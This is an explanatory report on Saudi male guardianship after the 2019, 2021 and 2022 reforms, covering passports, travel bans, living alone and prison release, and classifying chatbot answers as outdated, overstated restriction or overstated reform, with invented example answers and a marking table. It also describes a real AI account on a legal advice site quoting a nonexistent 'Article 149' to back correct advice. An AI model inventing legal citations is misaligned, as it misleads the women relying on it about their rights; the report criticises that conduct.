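# Outdated and overstated chatbot answers about Saudi male guardianship after the 2019 and 2021 reforms

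## Male guardianship in Saudi law, and how a chatbot comes to describe it

Male guardianship in Saudi Arabia is the body of laws, official practices and customs that gives a man authority over certain decisions of an adult woman in his family. Her guardian (*wali*) is usually her father, husband, brother or son. Until August 2019, a Saudi woman of any age needed his permission to obtain a passport and to travel abroad. The government then lifted both requirements for women aged 21 and over and made further changes in 2021 and 2022. But guardians kept other powers, especially over marriage.

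People ask AI assistants, the chatbots built on large language models, about Saudi male guardianship rules. Some answers present a repealed rule as current law, while others say the guardianship system has ended, although parts of it remain in force. To tell whether an answer is right, readers need to know something about the old system and how Saudi rules change.

This report also uses the Arabic term *mahram*, which means a woman's husband or a male relative too closely related to marry her. Officials or custom may expect a mahram to accompany her. The same man can be both her mahram and her guardian, but giving consent is part of the guardian's role.

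### What a guardian could decide before August 2019

Human Rights Watch's 2016 report *Boxed In* is the fullest account of the old system. A woman's first guardian was her father, and her husband took over when she married. If he died or they divorced, guardianship generally passed to her next oldest mahram, who could be a younger brother or her own son. A court could transfer guardianship to another relative, but activists said this was very hard to win unless the woman could prove severe abuse or show that the guardian was incapable, for instance because of old age.

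The state enforced the system most directly through its control of passports and foreign travel. Under Interior Ministry regulations, the guardian had to apply for a woman's passport and collect it, and the ministry barred her from leaving the country without his approval. From 2011 he could apply for the passport and approve her travel on Absher, the government's online platform, where he could authorize a single trip, several trips, or all travel until the passport expired. The authorities also sent him an automatic text message when she crossed the border, but they had suspended these alerts by early 2014. Formally, a woman needed no permission to travel within the country, including on flights between cities.

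The authority belonged to one particular man, and a husband kept it during a separation or while a divorce was pending. When a woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Reema tried to renew her passport while separated from her husband, she offered her father's signature, but officials insisted on her husband's. In another case, a father asked a judge to let him act as guardian so that his daughter could accept a university place abroad. The judge refused because the husband she was divorcing was still her guardian, and by the time the divorce was final, it was too late to accept the place.

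A woman's marriage contract needed her guardian's signature as well as her own. If he withheld it without good cause, she could sue, and the judge could order him to consent or act as guardian in his place. A commentator in the *Saudi Gazette* wrote that there were 755 such cases in 2014. A woman leaving prison also needed a guardian to sign her out. If her family refused to take her back, she stayed in prison or went to a state shelter. The same newspaper reported that shelters had taken in 2,706 women after prison over two years, most because their families would not take them home.

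By 2016 the state did not require a guardian's consent for a woman to work or receive medical care, but many employers and some hospitals did, and the government did not penalise them. Much of the system consisted of similar demands, which written rules neither required nor prohibited.

Human Rights Watch based these findings on Saudi laws and official documents and on interviews with 61 Saudis, most of them from Jeddah or Riyadh. The government did not grant its researchers visas, and the five ministries it wrote to did not reply. The evidence on passports and travel is still strong, because the Interior Ministry published the requirements on its own website. The interviews show that informal demands were made and how, but cannot show how often. One businesswoman told the researchers that wealthier families tended to be more open to women working and travelling. The Wire reported that a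 Saudi government rights official objected at the time, saying the system existed to protect and help women and was less restrictive than the organisation claimed. That objection has some force where practice varied between families or hospitals, but little on the exit permit.

### The layers of Saudi rules

Male guardianship in Saudi Arabia consists of several layers of rules controlled by different bodies, so a king could not end it quickly by repealing a single statute.

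Saudi law is based on Sharia, Islamic religious law, and supplemented by statutes. *A Brief Overview of the Saudi Arabian Legal System* (Ansary, 2008) explains that the Basic Law of 1992 makes the Quran and the Prophet's traditions the country's constitution, and that the state may make its own rules where no clear religious text governs the matter. Under *The Council of Ministers Law*, as published by the Saudi Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the king issues and amends laws by royal decree after the Council of Ministers, the cabinet, has deliberated. A law takes effect when the official gazette publishes it, unless its text provides otherwise. The Council also passes its own resolutions, which become final once the king approves them. The king can also make or change law without the Council, by royal order.

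Implementing regulations rank below statutes. They are the detailed rules that a ministry or other authority issues under a law and can change without changing the law itself. Ministry instructions rank below the regulations and include circulars, guidance documents and the steps listed on a government website. In the courts, according to Chambers' *Investing In... 2026*, a guide for foreign investors, judges have broad discretion in interpreting Sharia, and no doctrine of binding precedent obliges one judge to follow another.

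A change in one of these layers does not automatically change the others. In 2013, for example, the Council of Ministers decided that women must have their own national ID cards, which ended the formal need for a guardian's approval. But when Human Rights Watch checked the Interior Ministry's website for its 2016 report, the instructions there still required a "homemaker" to submit her husband's written consent. A woman who followed them would have sought permission she no longer needed.

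In February 2014 the Supreme Judicial Council, which oversees judges, told all courts to admit women on the strength of their ID cards, without a male relative to identify them. Some judges refused, and the Justice Ministry threatened disciplinary action. An activist told Human Rights Watch that some women brought printed copies of the council's circular to persuade court officers. A 2013 law made domestic abuse a crime, and its 2014 implementing regulations required officials to accept reports of abuse without the guardian's consent, but some police officers still asked women to file complaints through a male relative.

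Judges could also impose restrictions that no ministry had written. In November 2015 an appeals court upheld a sentence of 30 lashes for a man who had slapped his wife, and the judge reportedly ordered the wife not to leave the house without her husband's permission. In another case, a cousin sued to dissolve a woman's marriage because her husband's tribal lineage was lower than hers. The Supreme Court ruled for the couple in March 2015, but according to the woman, the lower court let the cousin bring a new case on the same grounds a month later.

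King Salman's order of 17 April 2017 is the clearest case of a reform that reached only one layer. It told government agencies to stop demanding a guardian's consent before serving a woman, unless existing regulations required it. Human Rights Watch (2017), which reviewed the two-page text, pointed out that this exception preserved the regulations on passports, foreign travel and marriage, which did require consent. The order also did not cover private employers or hospitals. It ended officials' habit of asking for consent that no regulation required. Agencies also had three months to list every procedure that needed a guardian's approval. Human Rights Watch noted in *Saudi Arabia Should Deliver Promised Reforms for Women* (2017) that the deadline passed in mid-July without word.

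Press coverage of the order shows how easily such a limit can be omitted. Arab News (2017) gave the exception in the opening sentence of its article but left it out of the headline, *Saudi women no longer need guardians’ consent to receive services*. Anyone who remembered only the headline would have believed that the reform was much larger than it was.

News reports tend to conflate two kinds of change. The state can stop requiring a guardian's consent, or it can forbid others to ask for it. Before 2019, Saudi reforms on work and medical care had mostly removed the state's own requirement, so a woman could be free to take a job under the ministry's rules while the employer still wanted her father's signature.

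### The changes since 2018

Four dates matter for everything that follows.

- **June 2018.** On the 24th the authorities lifted the ban on women driving. Weeks earlier, as Human Rights Watch recorded, they had begun arresting prominent women's rights activists.
- **August 2019.** Women aged 21 and over gained the right to obtain a passport and travel abroad without a guardian's permission.
- **June 2021.** The government amended a law in a way that the press widely reported as letting women live alone. Human Rights Watch's *Trapped* (2023) gives a much narrower reading, on which court orders to return a woman home no longer need immediate enforcement.
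- **March 2022.** Saudi Arabia issued its first written Personal Status Law, which covers marriage and the family and under which a disobedient wife can lose her maintenance (*nafaqa*), the living costs that her husband must pay.

None of these reforms ended guardianship as a whole. In 2023 Human Rights Watch still listed Saudi Arabia among the countries where a woman who has served her sentence cannot leave prison without a male guardian to accompany her. In November 2026 the human rights campaign group ALQST concluded in *Saudi Arabia* (2026) that, overall, the laws and institutional practices behind the system "remain largely intact", though it acknowledged that some reforms had increased women's participation in public life.

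### How an assistant produces an answer

One way an AI assistant can answer a question about Saudi law is from stored knowledge, meaning what the model can state from training alone. During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across a very large collection of documents, and the process adjusts billions of numerical values inside the model to improve its predictions. Facts in the documents influence those values. The model does not keep the documents to consult, and it has no copy of the law with the repealed articles marked.

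A chatbot's stored knowledge has a training cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. A model with a cutoff in July 2019 could only have described the old travel rule. Assistants in use in 2026 have cutoffs years later, so their training data cover the reform. But the data also still include older documents, and a lot of writing about Saudi women dates from before August 2019. The cutoff itself excludes only recent changes, such as a ministry circular from last month.

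The alternative is retrieval, in which the assistant turns the question into a search, fetches documents from the web or a fixed collection, and gives the model passages from them to read before it writes. Retrieval can find a rule that changed yesterday, but it can also return a page from 2016. In the press release that announced its guardianship report, Human Rights Watch (2016) wrote, "Women may not apply for a passport without male guardian approval". The sentence was correct at the time, but it is in the present tense and has no date, so if a search tool extracts it without the rest of the page, its wording doesn't show that it is old. Official sources are not always reliable either, as the Interior Ministry's page on ID cards showed.

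### Three kinds of error

Wrong answers about guardianship fall into three kinds. The examples here are invented.

An *outdated answer* states a repealed rule as current law. For example, a 30-year-old Saudi woman asks in 2026 how to renew her passport, and the assistant replies that her guardian must apply for her through Absher, which was true in 2018.

An *overstated restriction* is a real limit described as wider or stricter than it is. Suppose a student living in a university dormitory in Riyadh asks whether she can fly to Jeddah for the weekend, and the assistant replies that Saudi women may not take domestic flights without a guardian's permission. Some Saudi state universities do require a guardian's permission before a woman leaves campus accommodation. The reply extends that dormitory rule to all Saudi women taking domestic flights, a restriction that was not formally in force even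 under the old system.

An *overstated reform* is the opposite error, in which the assistant presents guardianship as abolished or a right as broader than it is in law or practice. Suppose a 28-year-old woman asks whether she can marry without her father's involvement, and the assistant replies that she can because Saudi Arabia abolished male guardianship in 2019. The 2019 reform dealt with passports and travel, and the 2022 law kept a role for the guardian in marriage.

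An answer is outdated if it was once correct and overstated if it never was. Some answers can't be classified until it is clear whether they describe official rules or employers' practice. The statement "A Saudi woman needs her guardian's permission to work" was already wrong in 2016 as a description of what the Labour Ministry required, but it could well have been right about what a particular bank or hospital would ask her to bring on her first day.

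## Passports and travel abroad since August 2019

Saudi Arabia ended guardians' control over adult women's passports and foreign travel in two steps. On 31 July 2019 the Council of Ministers amended the law on travel documents. On 18 August the interior minister amended the implementing regulations, which had contained the requirement for a guardian's permission.

In a 2018 case reported by Adnan Alshabrawi in the Saudi Gazette, a 24-year-old woman in Jeddah needed a passport to study abroad, but only her father could obtain it. She had lived with her mother for more than ten years and had not seen him in six. She petitioned the family court to remove him as her guardian, and the court compelled him to attend a hearing and then to get her the passport.

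### The decree and the regulations

The Council's decision, Resolution 684, became law through royal decree M/134. Both are dated 27/11/1440 in the Islamic calendar, which Ajel News' *Passports departments start to execute the amendments stated in the Royal Order* (2019) converts to 30 July. Human Rights Watch dates the decision to 31 July and its publication in the official gazette to 1 August.

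The decree amended three laws. Changes to the Civil Status Law let women register births, marriages and divorces and obtain family records, and changes to the Labor Law banned discrimination in employment. The passport changes were in the *Travel Document Law* (2000). Article 2 now entitles "any applicant holding Saudi Arabian citizenship" to a passport, in accordance with the implementing regulations. The earlier version, as quoted by the Gulf Labour Markets and Migration programme, also allowed a man's "spouse and children" to be added to a passport. The Council also repealed article 3, which had let a man include his wife and unmarried daughters on his own passport, so a woman now needs her own passport to travel abroad.

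The new wording is gender-neutral, but it still made passports subject to the regulations, so it did not free anyone from asking permission. Saudi officials announced that women over 21 could now leave the country without a guardian's permission, and BBC's *Saudi Arabia allows women to travel independently* (2019) attributed that rule to the published decrees. But Human Rights Watch found no reference to freedom of travel in the Council's decision and called on the authorities to clarify. The starting date was also unclear. The Saudi embassy in Washington gave late August for the passport changes, while officials told the Wall Street Journal that the reforms would take effect by late October.

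The minister's amendments of 18 August settled both points (Human Rights Watch, 2019). The old passport requirement had also applied to men and boys under 21, and the amendments kept it only for people under 21, male or female. They also deleted article 28, which made Saudi women's travel abroad subject to "applicable instructions". That phrase was the legal basis for demanding a guardian's permission at the border, although it does not mention a guardian.

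Women began using the new rule before the official announcement that it was in force. According to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia implements end to travel restrictions for Saudi women* (2019), the passports directorate published the change on its website on 19 August, and the newspaper Al-Yaum counted more than 1,000 women crossing the Eastern Province's borders within a few hours. On 20 August the Saudi Press Agency reported that passport and civil status offices throughout the kingdom had started applying the amendments.

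Many reports say that the reform covers women "over 21". The regulations require a guardian's permission only for travelers under 21, so a woman of exactly 21 can also travel without it.

### The rule for people under 21

Saudis under 21, both men and women, still need permission to get a passport and travel abroad. Those who are married, students with a government scholarship to study abroad, and employees on official trips can travel without it. The Saudi Gazette reported that scholarship students must provide a certificate from the Education Ministry and employees a letter from their employer. It applied the exemptions to obtaining travel documents, whereas Human Rights Watch applied them to travel.

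The sources also differ on who gives the permission. The 2019 accounts refer to a guardian, but Human Rights Watch wrote in 2023 that the consent of one parent is enough, which would let a mother give it. The organisation warned, without giving figures, that families may refuse daughters more often than sons, even though the rule is the same for both.

### What happened to Absher

The Interior Ministry changed its regulations before it updated its online platform, Absher. On 21 August 2019, users told Human Rights Watch that Absher still let men approve or reject female relatives' travel and did not let women apply for passports. The passports directorate told women over 21 to apply in person at its offices while it updated the platform.

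On 25 August the directorate denied that it would text the head of the family when a woman aged 21 or over travelled, according to Saudi Gazette's *When woman is traveling, no SMS to family head* (2019). The directorate said only the woman herself could see her passport information on Absher, and that she could visit the other Gulf Cooperation Council states on her national ID card without anyone's permission. Hazzazi's *Jawazat issues passports to Saudi women thru Absher* (2019) reported that by 9 September women aged 21 and over could obtain and renew passports online. The Saudi Gazette later reported that women who had trouble with the online process could book an appointment at a passport office.

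Guardians still log in to Absher to issue travel permits, but only for family members under 21, according to the directorate's instructions, which the Saudi newspaper Okaz reported in July 2026. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2023 that a guardian can also cancel these dependants' permission and see a log of their trips, with dates and destinations.

A chatbot's answer can mention Absher without being outdated. Saudis also use the platform for ID cards, traffic fines and pilgrimage permits. A 30-year-old woman can renew her passport there through her own account, and the answer is wrong only if it tells her to use her father's account.

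### Passports for children

Before the reform, only fathers or other male guardians could give permission for a child's passport or foreign travel. Accounts of the new rule conflict. The Saudi Gazette reported on 20 August 2019 that only the father could apply for a passport for a child under 15. Human Rights Watch's 2023 report says that either parent can apply for a passport for a child under 18 and allow the child to travel, unless the other parent has stipulated that their permission is necessary.

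Human Rights Watch's account is probably the better guide to the rule. It is later and more detailed, and it includes the exception for a parent who objects. The newspaper made its claim in a background paragraph without citing a legal provision. However, Human Rights Watch's account does not show that every passport office will serve a married mother who comes without the father.

The evidence is firmer for a mother with custody. Human Rights Watch's August 2019 account listed mothers with primary custody among those who could apply for a child's passport and authorise travel. *Saudi Passport Timeline* (2025), from the Saudi reference site Saudipedia, also includes custodial mothers in its summary of the reform. More recently, Okaz reported that under the passports directorate's procedure, a custodial parent of either sex with an official custody deed can book an appointment to obtain or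 renew the child's passport, and can issue a travel permit online. Deeds from before the amendments remain valid for this purpose unless they forbid travel with the child.

An assistant is therefore wrong to tell a divorced mother with a custody deed that only the father can apply. A careful answer to a married mother would mention that the father may object and suggest that she confirm the procedure with the passports directorate.

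### What a guardian might still do

The new regulations removed the requirement for a guardian's permission but did not state that women have a right to travel. Human Rights Watch pointed this out in August 2019 and warned that a guardian might seek a court order to keep a female relative in the country.

Article 6 of the Travel Document Law allows only a court ruling, or a decision by the interior minister or the head of State Security, to bar a person from travelling. The minister or security chief must have specific security reasons and set a time limit, and the person must be notified within a week of any ruling or decision. A father's objection is therefore not enough to stop his adult daughter at the airport. But the article does not list the grounds on which a court may impose a ban, so it does not rule out a father asking a court for one.

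It is hard to establish whether Saudi courts have issued such orders since 2019. In the summary of its 2023 report, Human Rights Watch includes Saudi Arabia among the places where guardians can have women banned from travelling, either through a court or by notifying the authorities, but its chapter on the country gives no example. The report does give an example from Gaza, where a 19-year-old's father applied for a ban when she had a scholarship in Turkey. According to the Saudi chapter, the authorities can also bar a spouse or child from leaving the country while a court case is under way, which could affect a woman in a divorce or custody dispute.

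In the closest Saudi case, the family of the writer Maryam al-Otaibi sued her for living and travelling alone without her father's permission. According to *Women in Saudi Arabia to be allowed to live, travel*, a press article on the 2021 amendment, the dispute lasted from 2017 to 2020 and she won. It began under the old travel rules, and the court's reported reasoning concerned her right to choose where to live, so the case offers little evidence of how a judge would now treat a father's request for a travel ban. There is no documented example of a guardian obtaining an order solely to stop a woman of 21 or over from going abroad after the reform. Such orders may exist, since a woman could have good reasons not to publicise a family lawsuit.

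Women face a clearer restriction on studying abroad. As of 2023, according to Human Rights Watch, the Education Ministry required a woman's guardian to sign a form consenting to her studies abroad and a mahram to stay with her throughout. Many Saudi cultural missions abroad did not enforce the second requirement, but some did. Women divorced from Saudi men also told Human Rights Watch (2023) that husbands can withhold consent to their wives' higher education abroad. So a 25-year-old woman may be able to travel to London without her father's permission but still need his signature to take a degree course there.

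Guardians and relatives can also file an absence report (*taghayyub*), a complaint to the police that a woman has left home. This power is separate from the old exit permit.

### Travel bans imposed by the state

The Saudi state also imposes travel bans that are unrelated to guardianship. Loujain al-Hathloul, who campaigned for women's right to drive, was in prison when the government announced the 2019 reform. In December 2020 a court sentenced her to almost six years under cybercrime and counterterrorism laws. It suspended part of the sentence, and she left prison in February 2021 after 1,001 days in detention. TRT World's *Saudi court upholds activist Hathloul's five-year travel ban* reports that the court made a five-year ban on foreign travel a condition of her release and rejected her appeal in March.

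Her father's permission could not have lifted that ban. Her age did not exempt her from it, because the age-21 rule removes only the need for a guardian's consent. ALQST reported in November 2026 that unofficial restrictions on her movement had continued after the court's ban expired, and that the authorities had stopped her from travelling three times between June 2025 and January 2026. These restrictions are hard to reconcile with article 6 unless a new ruling or ministerial decision authorised them.

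Men and women can also face travel bans over debts. Legit.ng's *Saudi Arabia ends automatic debt travel bans, sets 3-year limit* (2026) describes a new Enforcement Law, in force since late October 2026, that requires the authorities to try to seize a debtor's assets before imposing a travel ban. A ban can last up to three years for each enforcement order and six years in total, and the authorities cannot keep one in place over a debt of 50,000 riyals or less.

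According to Israel National News' *US warns Americans* (2026), the US State Department warned in its September 2026 travel advisory that Saudi exit bans on US citizens had followed family, financial and labour disputes, and that some bans continued after the dispute was over. A relative can therefore be involved in a case that leads to a ban without having a guardian's power to refuse permission to travel.

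### One question, four answers

The four answers below are invented examples, written as if an assistant had been asked in late 2026, "Can a 25-year-old Saudi woman fly abroad without her father's consent?"

An outdated answer:

> No. Her father must approve the trip through Absher. Without his permission, passport control will not let her leave.

This was correct until August 2019, assuming that her father was her guardian.

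An overstated restriction:

> She no longer needs her father's consent, but a mahram must accompany her for the whole trip.

The first half is right, but the second wrongly applies the Education Ministry's condition for women studying abroad to all foreign travel. A woman who believes it might buy an unnecessary ticket for her brother to join her on a week's holiday in Istanbul, or stay at home because no male relative can go with her.

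An overstated reform:

> Yes. Saudi Arabia abolished male guardianship in 2019, and the law now guarantees every woman the right to leave the country. Nobody can stop her from travelling.

The answer is right to open with "yes," but its explanation is wrong. Guardianship still applies in other areas, and the 2019 texts contain no such guarantee. Courts and security authorities can still ban individuals from traveling. The mistake matters most to someone like al-Hathloul, or to a woman in a family lawsuit, who might buy a ticket without checking whether she is free to leave.

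An accurate answer:

Since August 2019, Saudi women aged 21 and over have been able to get a passport and travel abroad without a guardian's permission. A court or the security authorities can still impose a travel ban, so a woman involved in a legal case should check for one before she travels. The Education Ministry may separately ask for a guardian's consent if she is going abroad to study.

The order of the sentences matters because most 25-year-olds asking this question need the "yes" and may never need the rest. Putting the possible court order first would give a risk with no documented example more prominence than the rule that applies to nearly everyone. But leaving out travel bans would mislead the few women who face one.

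Unlike these examples, one real answer supports a correct conclusion with a nonexistent article of law. In Mahkamaty's *Guardianship questions*, an undated exchange on a legal advice website, a 21-year-old woman asks whether her guardian can stop her from travelling. The site's AI account, which had posted about 16,000 answers, correctly replies that she does not normally need a guardian's permission. But it quotes "Article 149" of the travel documents law, in which the state supposedly guarantees the freedom to leave and return. The law has only 15 articles, and none contains that guarantee.

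The practical advice is right, but the invented article gives the woman the positive right that Human Rights Watch found missing from the reform. Checking only whether the assistant said "yes" would have missed this problem. The AI account also did not answer her question about how to end the guardianship and become her own guardian.

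## Living alone: what the June 2021 amendment changed

The chatbot in that exchange invented an article of law. People who ask about living alone often see a similarly unreliable quotation, which came from newspapers. In June 2021 the press reported that Saudi law now said, "An adult woman has the right to choose where to live." The article that supposedly contains this sentence is a list of court judgments that take effect immediately, and the 2021 amendment removed four Arabic words from it.

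The June 2021 amendment gave some protection to women whose families take them to court. It did not create a right to live alone, and families still had other ways to force a woman to return home.

### The newspaper story

*Saudi Arabia allows adult women to live independently without male guardian approval* (2021), from the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, is typical of the coverage. It reported that the legal authorities had removed paragraph (b) of article 169 of the Law of Procedure before Sharia Courts, which had supposedly required single, divorced and widowed women to be handed over to their guardians. Besides the sentence on choosing a home, the replacement text reportedly allowed a guardian to report a woman only if he had evidence of a crime, and ended the practice of handing women over to their guardians after a prison sentence.

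Dawn took the story from Gulf News, a Dubai newspaper, and quoted an interview from the Saudi newspaper Makkah. TRT World's *Saudi Arabia allows single women to live separately without male consent* (2021) also relied on Gulf News, which had cited Makkah, and GDN Online credited Makkah as well. The apparently wide coverage therefore traces back to one newspaper. The only person Dawn quoted on the amendment was a lawyer, Naif Al Mansi, who told Makkah that families could no longer sue daughters for living alone and that the courts would refuse such cases. Neither Dawn nor TRT World gave the number or date of a royal decree, which readers would need to find the text.

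### What article 169 provides

Human Rights Watch identifies the decree as M/92 of 3 June 2021, which amended article 169(b) of the 2013 civil procedure law. It says the decree deleted wording that required immediate enforcement of court decisions to send a woman to her mahram. Human Rights Watch took this to suggest that the police no longer had to arrest women and return them to a male relative under such judgments, but said the effect on police practice was unclear.

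The official texts support this account. The Saudi Ministry of Justice (2013) printed the law's original Arabic version in its journal. Article 169 required immediate enforcement of judgments in urgent matters, in certain family matters, and on the wages of servants, labourers and some other workers. Paragraph (b) listed the family matters: maintenance, payment for breastfeeding, housing, visits to a child, the handing over of a child to its custodian "or a woman to her mahram", and the separation of spouses. The Saudi Ministry of Investment's English edition of the *Law of Civil Procedure* (2013), exported in February 2025, has the same list but omits the handing over of a woman to her mahram.

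The press account is wrong on several points that anyone can check. Paragraph (b) still exists. Its old wording referred to a woman and her mahram and did not mention guardians or single, divorced and widowed women. Article 169 concerns the timing of enforcement and contains nothing about choosing where to live, a guardian's evidence of a crime, or release from prison. Article 9 of the same law does let a person designate a place of residence, but only as an extra address for court notices.

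The newspapers presented the quoted sentence as the new text of article 169, but the article does not contain it. The sentence could conceivably come from a ministry circular or some other instruction. Human Rights Watch's 2023 chapter on Saudi Arabia mentions no such guarantee in any other law, and points out that the constitution does not guarantee freedom of movement.

The story is harder to check because the law goes by two names. The press called it the Law of Procedure before Sharia Courts, while the investment ministry calls it the Law of Civil Procedure. Searching for the press's title can lead to the *Law of Procedure before Sharia Courts* (2000), an older statute that the University of Minnesota still hosts in an archived collection. Its articles are numbered differently, with the general rule on where to file a lawsuit in article 34 rather than article 36, where the 2013 law has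 it. The 2021 decree did not amend the older statute, so its article 169 can't be used to check the story.

The ministry's English edition can also mislead readers. It labels article 31 as modified but not article 169, so a reader has to compare article 169 with the 2013 Arabic text to notice that anything was removed.

### What the deletion does for a woman in court

Suppose that before June 2021 a family court ordered a 26-year-old woman to return to her father. She normally had 30 days to appeal, but the judgment took effect immediately, even if she appealed, because article 169 listed her kind of case. Her father could obtain a sealed copy of the judgment with an instruction to every government agency to enforce it, "even if it requires the use of force by the police". She could ask the appeal court to halt enforcement, but the court could do so only if it expected to overturn the judgment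 and feared serious harm. She could therefore be sent back to her father's house before winning her appeal.

Since the amendment, such a judgment no longer qualifies for immediate enforcement as a family matter. Her father would ordinarily have to wait until she had lost her appeal or missed the deadline for filing one. This helps a woman who has good grounds for appeal and somewhere to stay in the meantime. But article 169 determines only when the authorities enforce a judgment. The deletion does not forbid judges to order a woman home, and the instruction to use police force if necessary is still in article 168.

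On a broader reading, the government may have removed the phrase to tell the courts to stop issuing these orders. Al Mansi's comments to Makkah fit that reading, and as a practising lawyer he may have known of changes in the courts that do not appear in the statute. However, Saudi judges apply Sharia as well as statutes, so a father does not need a line in article 169 to bring a claim. In 2023, Human Rights Watch wrote that parents, guardians and husbands could still bring claims of disobedience. A circular telling judges to reject claims against adult daughters would settle the question, but neither the press reports nor Human Rights Watch cites one.

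A woman's lawyer has a better argument under the Personal Status Law of 2022 than under article 169. Guardianship ends at 18 under article 157 of the 2022 law, as Human Rights Watch noted in March 2023, although the law still requires a woman to have a male guardian to marry. If a father's guardianship over his 26-year-old daughter has ended for everything except marriage, it is hard to see what authority he has to decide where she lives. A judge could still answer that Sharia imposes a separate duty to obey one's parents.

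### The case of Maryam al-Otaibi

TRT World linked the amendment to the case of Maryam al-Otaibi, a writer whose family sued her for living and travelling alone. She had moved from Qassim, a very conservative province, to Riyadh, where supporters helped her rent an apartment and find work. Her father complained to the police that she had left home and was working without his permission, and she spent more than 100 days in prison.

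TRT World describes the amendment as part of the ruling in her favour. That cannot be literally true, because the change came by royal decree in 2021 and her dispute had ended the year before. The ruling may have encouraged the government to act, but TRT World gives no evidence that it did.

Al-Otaibi won while article 169 still provided for the immediate return of a woman to her mahram, so at least one Saudi court had accepted a woman's choice of home before the amendment. This also weakens the claim that the amendment first made it lawful for women to live alone. One judge's ruling does not bind another, so a different judge could still decide against a woman in her position.

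Her case may also explain the famous sentence, which reads like a judge's conclusion and appears nowhere in article 169. The court's reported reasoning concerned her right to choose where to live. A lawyer or journalist discussing the ruling and the amendment together could have attributed that reasoning to the statute, though this is a guess.

### A wife's legal residence

The newspapers wrote about single, divorced and widowed women. The relevant change for wives came in August 2019, when the government amended article 30 of the Civil Status Law. Human Rights Watch reports that the amendment removed wording that required women to live with their husbands.

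A wife who moves out therefore no longer breaks that provision. But her husband can still file a disobedience complaint in court, and she may lose her maintenance until she returns. Dawn's headline about "adult women" did not distinguish wives from other women. An assistant that repeats the headline to a married woman could lead her to think she can move out without legal consequences.

### Absence reports

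After an absence report (*taghayyub*), like the complaint al-Otaibi's father made, the police may look for a woman without a court judgment. Article 169 deals only with judgments, so its amendment did not abolish these reports.

According to Human Rights Watch's 2023 report, they have in the past led to arrest, forced return and imprisonment. Some women who fled abuse, or tried to report it, spent months in detention on charges of disobedience. TRT World cites a labour ministry figure of 577 women who tried to flee their homes within Saudi Arabia in 2015. It adds that the true number is probably much higher, because many families do not report runaways for fear of stigma. The figure does not show how many the police found or sent back.

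Police practice since June 2021 is less certain. Human Rights Watch knew of no new guidance to officers and concluded that women might still face arrest and forced return. This is reasonable, but the sources the group cites for earlier arrests date from February 2021 or before, so they cannot show whether the police changed their behaviour after the amendment.

ALQST made a stronger claim in November 2026. It said that police may press women who report abuse to reconcile with their abusers, or may return them to their families against their will. It also said it had documented cases in which officers cooperated with fathers, husbands and brothers instead of protecting the women. ALQST campaigns against the guardianship system, and its statement gives neither the number of cases nor their dates. The statement supports the view that forced returns continue, but doesn't show whether they have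 become rarer.

Saudi officials have acknowledged that some men misuse guardianship. Dawn reports that in February 2019 the public prosecutor, Saud al-Mojeb, promised to protect women, children and parents from people who abuse guardianship powers. A woman could cite that promise if her father made a malicious report, but it did not take away his ability to make one.

### Care institutions and release from prison

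If the police do not send a woman home, she may end up in a *Dar al-Re'aya*, a state "care" institution. ALQST says the authorities can arbitrarily detain women and girls there for disobedience or violating social norms. It also links these institutions to ill-treatment, degrading conditions and restrictions on movement. Women also go to them to escape violent relatives, so a woman who asks the state for shelter may lose her freedom.

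According to Human Rights Watch's 2023 report, women in prisons and shelters have had to stay there after completing their sentences until they reconciled with their families or obtained a new guardian. Occasionally, a woman could leave only after an arranged marriage made her husband her guardian.

This conflicts with 2021 press reports that prisons would no longer hand women over to their guardians, though the two claims are not exact opposites. A prison could protect a woman from being forced home by refusing to hand her over to her father, and still refuse to let her leave alone. She would then stay in prison or move to a shelter.

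Human Rights Watch's account is more reliable than the press claim, but some of its evidence is old. The 2023 report draws on Human Rights Watch (2016), an ALQST report from July 2021 and a Middle East Eye article about shelters from May 2022. Only the article was published well after the amendment. The press claim is weaker because the provision that supposedly contained the new rule does not deal with prisoners.

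ALQST's 2026 statement does not resolve the conflict. It mentions the journalist Maha al-Rafidi, who was still in prison more than a year after her six-year sentence expired. But ALQST describes her as a prisoner of conscience and does not attribute her continued detention to the lack of a guardian.

### Renting a home

A woman whose family has no objection may still have trouble finding somewhere to live. Saudi women told Human Rights Watch in 2016 that landlords generally preferred to deal with men and that renting or buying property was difficult without a male relative. The organisation repeated this evidence in 2023 and noted that no anti-discrimination law prevented landlords from turning women away.

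These interviews can't show how common the problem is now. They took place before women could drive or travel abroad without permission, and landlords may have become more used to single female tenants since then. An assistant can reasonably warn a woman that a landlord might ask for her father's signature, but it should not present that as a legal requirement.

The rules for hotels are clearer. Since 2008 the authorities have allowed women who show identification to book a room and stay alone, a rule confirmed in 2019. If a chatbot tells a woman in 2026 that she needs a guardian to check in, its advice is 18 years out of date.

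Dormitory rules on leaving campus vary between universities. Human Rights Watch reports that some may apply even when a student is ill. Taif University announced in 2018 that it would stop asking for parental consent, following the king's 2017 order on government services. Foreign women who come to Saudi Arabia on a scholarship must have a mahram with them during their studies. A correct answer for a student therefore depends on her university and on whether she is Saudi.

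### Marking an answer right or wrong

Suppose an assistant writes, "Since 2021, Saudi law has given adult women the right to choose where they live." A careful marker who checks this against Dawn will pass it, while an equally careful one who checks it against article 169 will fail it. The official text is the better standard for claims about what the law provides, but it doesn't show what police officers, prisons or landlords do.

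The table applies that distinction to some invented claims.

| Claim in an answer | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Article 169 gives adult women the right to choose where to live. | Wrong: overstated reform | The article lists judgments for immediate enforcement and contains no such right. |
| Courts must have a woman returned to her mahram at once, even if she appeals. | Wrong: outdated | Decree M/92 removed these judgments from the list in June 2021. |
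| A father can no longer report his adult daughter to the police for leaving home. | Wrong: overstated reform | Human Rights Watch still described absence reports in 2023, and the amendment did not cover them. |
| A woman needs a male relative to sign her lease. | Wrong as law, possibly right in practice | Some landlords may insist on it. |
| A woman can leave prison without a guardian. | Unsettled | The 2021 press reports and Human Rights Watch disagree, and recent evidence is thin. |

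For the unsettled claim, a marker should consider how certain the answer sounds. An assistant deserves full credit for reporting the disagreement, but not for confidently asserting either version, even if later evidence proves that version right.

The claim that an unmarried woman "needs her guardian's permission to live alone" could mean two things. If it refers to a written permit, it is an overstated restriction, because neither article 169 nor Human Rights Watch's account of current Saudi law includes one. But it may be a poor description of the real risk that a woman who leaves without her father's agreement may face a police report. The marker should read the rest of the answer before deciding which meaning applies.

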